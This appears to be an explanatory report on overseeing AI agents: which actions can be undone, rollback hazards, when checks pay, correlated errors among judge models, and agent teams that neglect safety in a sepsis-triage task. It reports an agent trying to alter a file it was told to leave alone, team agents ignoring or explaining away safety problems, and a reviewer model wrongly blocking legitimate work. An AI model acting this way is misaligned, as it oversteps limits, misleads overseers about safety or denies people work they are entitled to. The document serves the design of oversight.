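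An action belongs in R1 only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user already has the power to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion fails the second condition and is R3, because a copy of the data existed but only Railway could restore it.

A tool's name is often not enough to classify it. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs and reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored a draft from a rich-text editor.

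Undoing an agent's action can also destroy work that other people have done since. In another test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the snapshot from before the agent's edit erased the colleague's change in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge left the decision to a person. Restoring a snapshot is therefore safer after a review an hour after the action than after one the following week.

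Using the classes doesn't necessarily reduce how often an agent asks permission. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody attacked the agent. A policy of asking permission for R2 and above, and treating web access as a possible leak once the agent had read any data, would have interrupted these runs 1,904 times, about one call in five. Asking before every write would have interrupted them 1,895 times. In attacked runs, however, the policy would have paused all 29 harmful actions, while the simpler rule would have paused 18.

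### Effects that survive a rollback

If the shop's agent emails one customer's address to another customer, deleting the email doesn't make the recipient forget the address. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the message.

An excessive refund is hard to undo because the shop can't charge the customer's card again without permission, so it has to ask for the money back. If the agent refunds too little, the shop can pay the rest. When an agent is unsure about an amount, the smaller payment is therefore easier to correct.

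A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. If the harness holds refunds and emails for an hour before releasing them, a reviewer can examine the finished run and still cancel them. The reviewer then has nearly all the information of an output review before the payment goes out. Customers have to wait an hour, which matters little for a refund but a great deal for a password reset.

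Rollbacks can cause new harm when the agent tries again. Suppose the agent saves its state, pays a refund, gets stuck while writing the email, and returns to the saved state. The refund has already gone out, but the restored context contains no trace of it, so the agent may pay a second time. AgentRewind does not rerun the steps before the restored point, so it doesn't repeat their effects. The agent's only record of the steps it abandons after that point is its own note.

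The harness should therefore keep a list of outside effects that no rewind can erase. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict retries. Payment services commonly offer a related protection, where each request carries a unique key and the service ignores a second request with the same key. The harness has to issue the key, because an agent that rewrites the request may also make up a new key.

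### When a check pays for itself

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave factories a rule for deciding whether to inspect items. The factory divides the cost of inspecting one item by the cost of letting a defective item through. It should inspect every item if the share of defective items is higher than the result, and none if the share is lower. If a check on an agent's action costs 5 cents and a mistaken action costs $50, the threshold is 0.05/50, or 0.1%. A company whose agent gets 0.2% of its actions wrong should therefore check them all.

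Deming's rule assumes that an inspection catches every defect and never rejects a good item. For an imperfect check, the value per action is

p × r × L − c − (1 − p) × f × a

where p is the error rate, r the recall, L the loss from an error that gets through, c the cost of running the check, f the false-positive rate and a the cost of a false alarm.

With an error rate of 0.2%, a recall of 90% and a loss of $50 per error, the check prevents losses of 0.002 × 0.9 × $50, or 9 cents per action. Running it costs 5 cents. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct actions and a clerk spends $2 worth of time on each, false alarms cost another 2 cents. That leaves a gain of 2 cents, before subtracting the 0.4 cents it costs to handle genuine alarms. At a false-positive rate of 2% the gain disappears, and at 3% the shop loses 2 cents on every action it checks.

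A false alarm can do much more harm than wasting a clerk's time if it stops the agent from finishing its work. In the tests by Zhuang and colleagues, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 62.2% to 34.1% when a small model reviewed each action and blocked those it judged unsafe. Some of the blocks were justified, such as one that stopped the agent from altering a reference file it had been told to leave alone. But the reviewing model had only 4 billion parameters, and the harness also blocked an action whenever it couldn't read the model's reply. GPT-5.4 mini, which solved far fewer tasks than GPT-5.4 without the reviews, did about as well with them.

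The loss L varies far more between actions than the other terms do. A lookup that changes nothing has a loss close to zero, so a 5-cent check on it is almost never worthwhile. Deleting a company's database might cost $100,000. Even if only one deletion in 100,000 is a mistake, a check with 90% recall is worth 0.00001 × 0.9 × $100,000, or 90 cents. Nobody can measure such a low error rate reliably, but the check would still be worth 5 cents if the true rate were ten times lower. This average can also understate the check's value to a small company, which may not survive a single $100,000 loss.

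Operations researchers have studied where to inspect along a production line since the 1960s. The usual advice is to inspect just before an expensive step and just before an irreversible one, such as sealing a part inside a casing. For an AI agent, that means checking a fact before the agent does an hour of work that depends on it, and checking a payment before it goes out.

### When a later check is worth more

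An output review saves less per error than input screening because the shop has to repair what the agent did. If R is the cost that remains when a reviewer catches the error, including the repair, the review's benefit is p × r × (L − R). With a $50 loss and a $10 repair, 90% recall is worth 7.2 cents per action instead of 9. If the action can't be undone and nothing can reduce the loss, R equals L and the review saves nothing on that action. It may still pay for itself by exposing something that would cause more errors, such as an outdated help page.

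Reviewers have more information after the run, so they may catch more errors than an earlier check would. Suppose an action check catches 60% of errors and an output review catches 90%, at the same cost. The action check saves 0.6 × $50, or $30 per error. The review saves 0.9 × ($50 − R), which is more than $30 as long as R is below $16.67. In general, the later check is the better choice when

R / L < 1 − (recall of the early check / recall of the late check)

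A coding agent's edit to a saved file usually meets this condition, since restoring the file takes minutes. Menzies and colleagues' finding that late fixes to software took only slightly longer than early ones also concerns this kind of work, done before the software is delivered.

The mistaken $89 refund is different because the shop may not get the money back. Suppose it spends $5 on writing to each overpaid customer, and 40% of them return the money. The shop recovers $35.60 on average, so each caught error still costs it an average of $58.40, or about 66% of the loss. Even an output review that found every wrong refund would save less than an action check that caught 35% of them.

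### What a second check adds

If an agent gets 2% of its actions wrong, 200 out of 10,000 actions are wrong. A check with 90% recall misses 20 of them. If a second check with 80% recall misses errors independently of the first, it catches 16 of those 20, and 4 get through. But if the same errors are hard for both checks, and the second catches only 40% of what the first misses, 12 get through.

The second check may be worth buying only if it is independent of the first. If each error costs $50, the second check saves $800 per 10,000 actions when the two are independent and $400 when they aren't. At 5 cents per action, running it on those actions costs about $500.

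An experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 is the classic evidence against assuming independence. Engineers had proposed writing several versions of a critical program separately and letting them vote, hoping they would rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran them all on a million test inputs. Individually, the programs were very reliable, but programmers who had never spoken to each other made mistakes on the same difficult cases, and at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independence would predict.

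Language models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave models pairs of responses and compared their choice of the better one with trusted labels. Ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The number of independent judges that would carry as much statistical information is

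n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. For these ten judges it comes to about 3.5.

The errors of the better judges were more strongly correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs in one dataset, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.56 raises that to about 4.8%. The second judge would then be right on only about 40% of the pairs that the first got wrong, compared with 92% of all pairs.

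The true overlap may be somewhat smaller, because some of the trusted labels are probably wrong. When three good judges all give the right answer to a mislabelled pair, the calculation counts a shared error. Choosing between two responses also differs from checking an agent's actions. But the result agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that eight AI reviewers tended to miss the same security flaws.

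Using models from different companies didn't help much, since frontier models from different providers shared errors about as often as three Gemini models did. The correlation between the errors of a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07. Yet a majority vote of six frontier models and five open ones was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. A weak but independent judge may be more useful for flagging cases that need a closer look than for casting an equal vote.

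A different kind of model doesn't necessarily make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper and faster type of judge on scoring tasks. The two types made correlated errors, and passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains. The cause could be shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters, but the data aren't enough to tell which. A second check is more likely to help if it has different evidence, such as the shop's current refund policy.

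### Agents that leave the checking to others

Adding checkers can also make each checker less careful. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager agent split the work into eight parts, one for each coding agent.

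No program could meet both of the task's goals, which were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. In the test set of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the first goal required catching at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 already costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers measured which one they favored.

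With Claude Mythos Preview, programs built by teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs built by single agents, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so we can learn little about one team by testing another.

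Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the combined program was safe. When they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Developers often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, but here that meant no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

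Adding reviewers didn't reliably fix this. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. None of these closed the gap in the sepsis task, even when the reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the entire system. A team did about as well as a single agent when the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and gave one coder responsibility for meeting them and permission to change any file.
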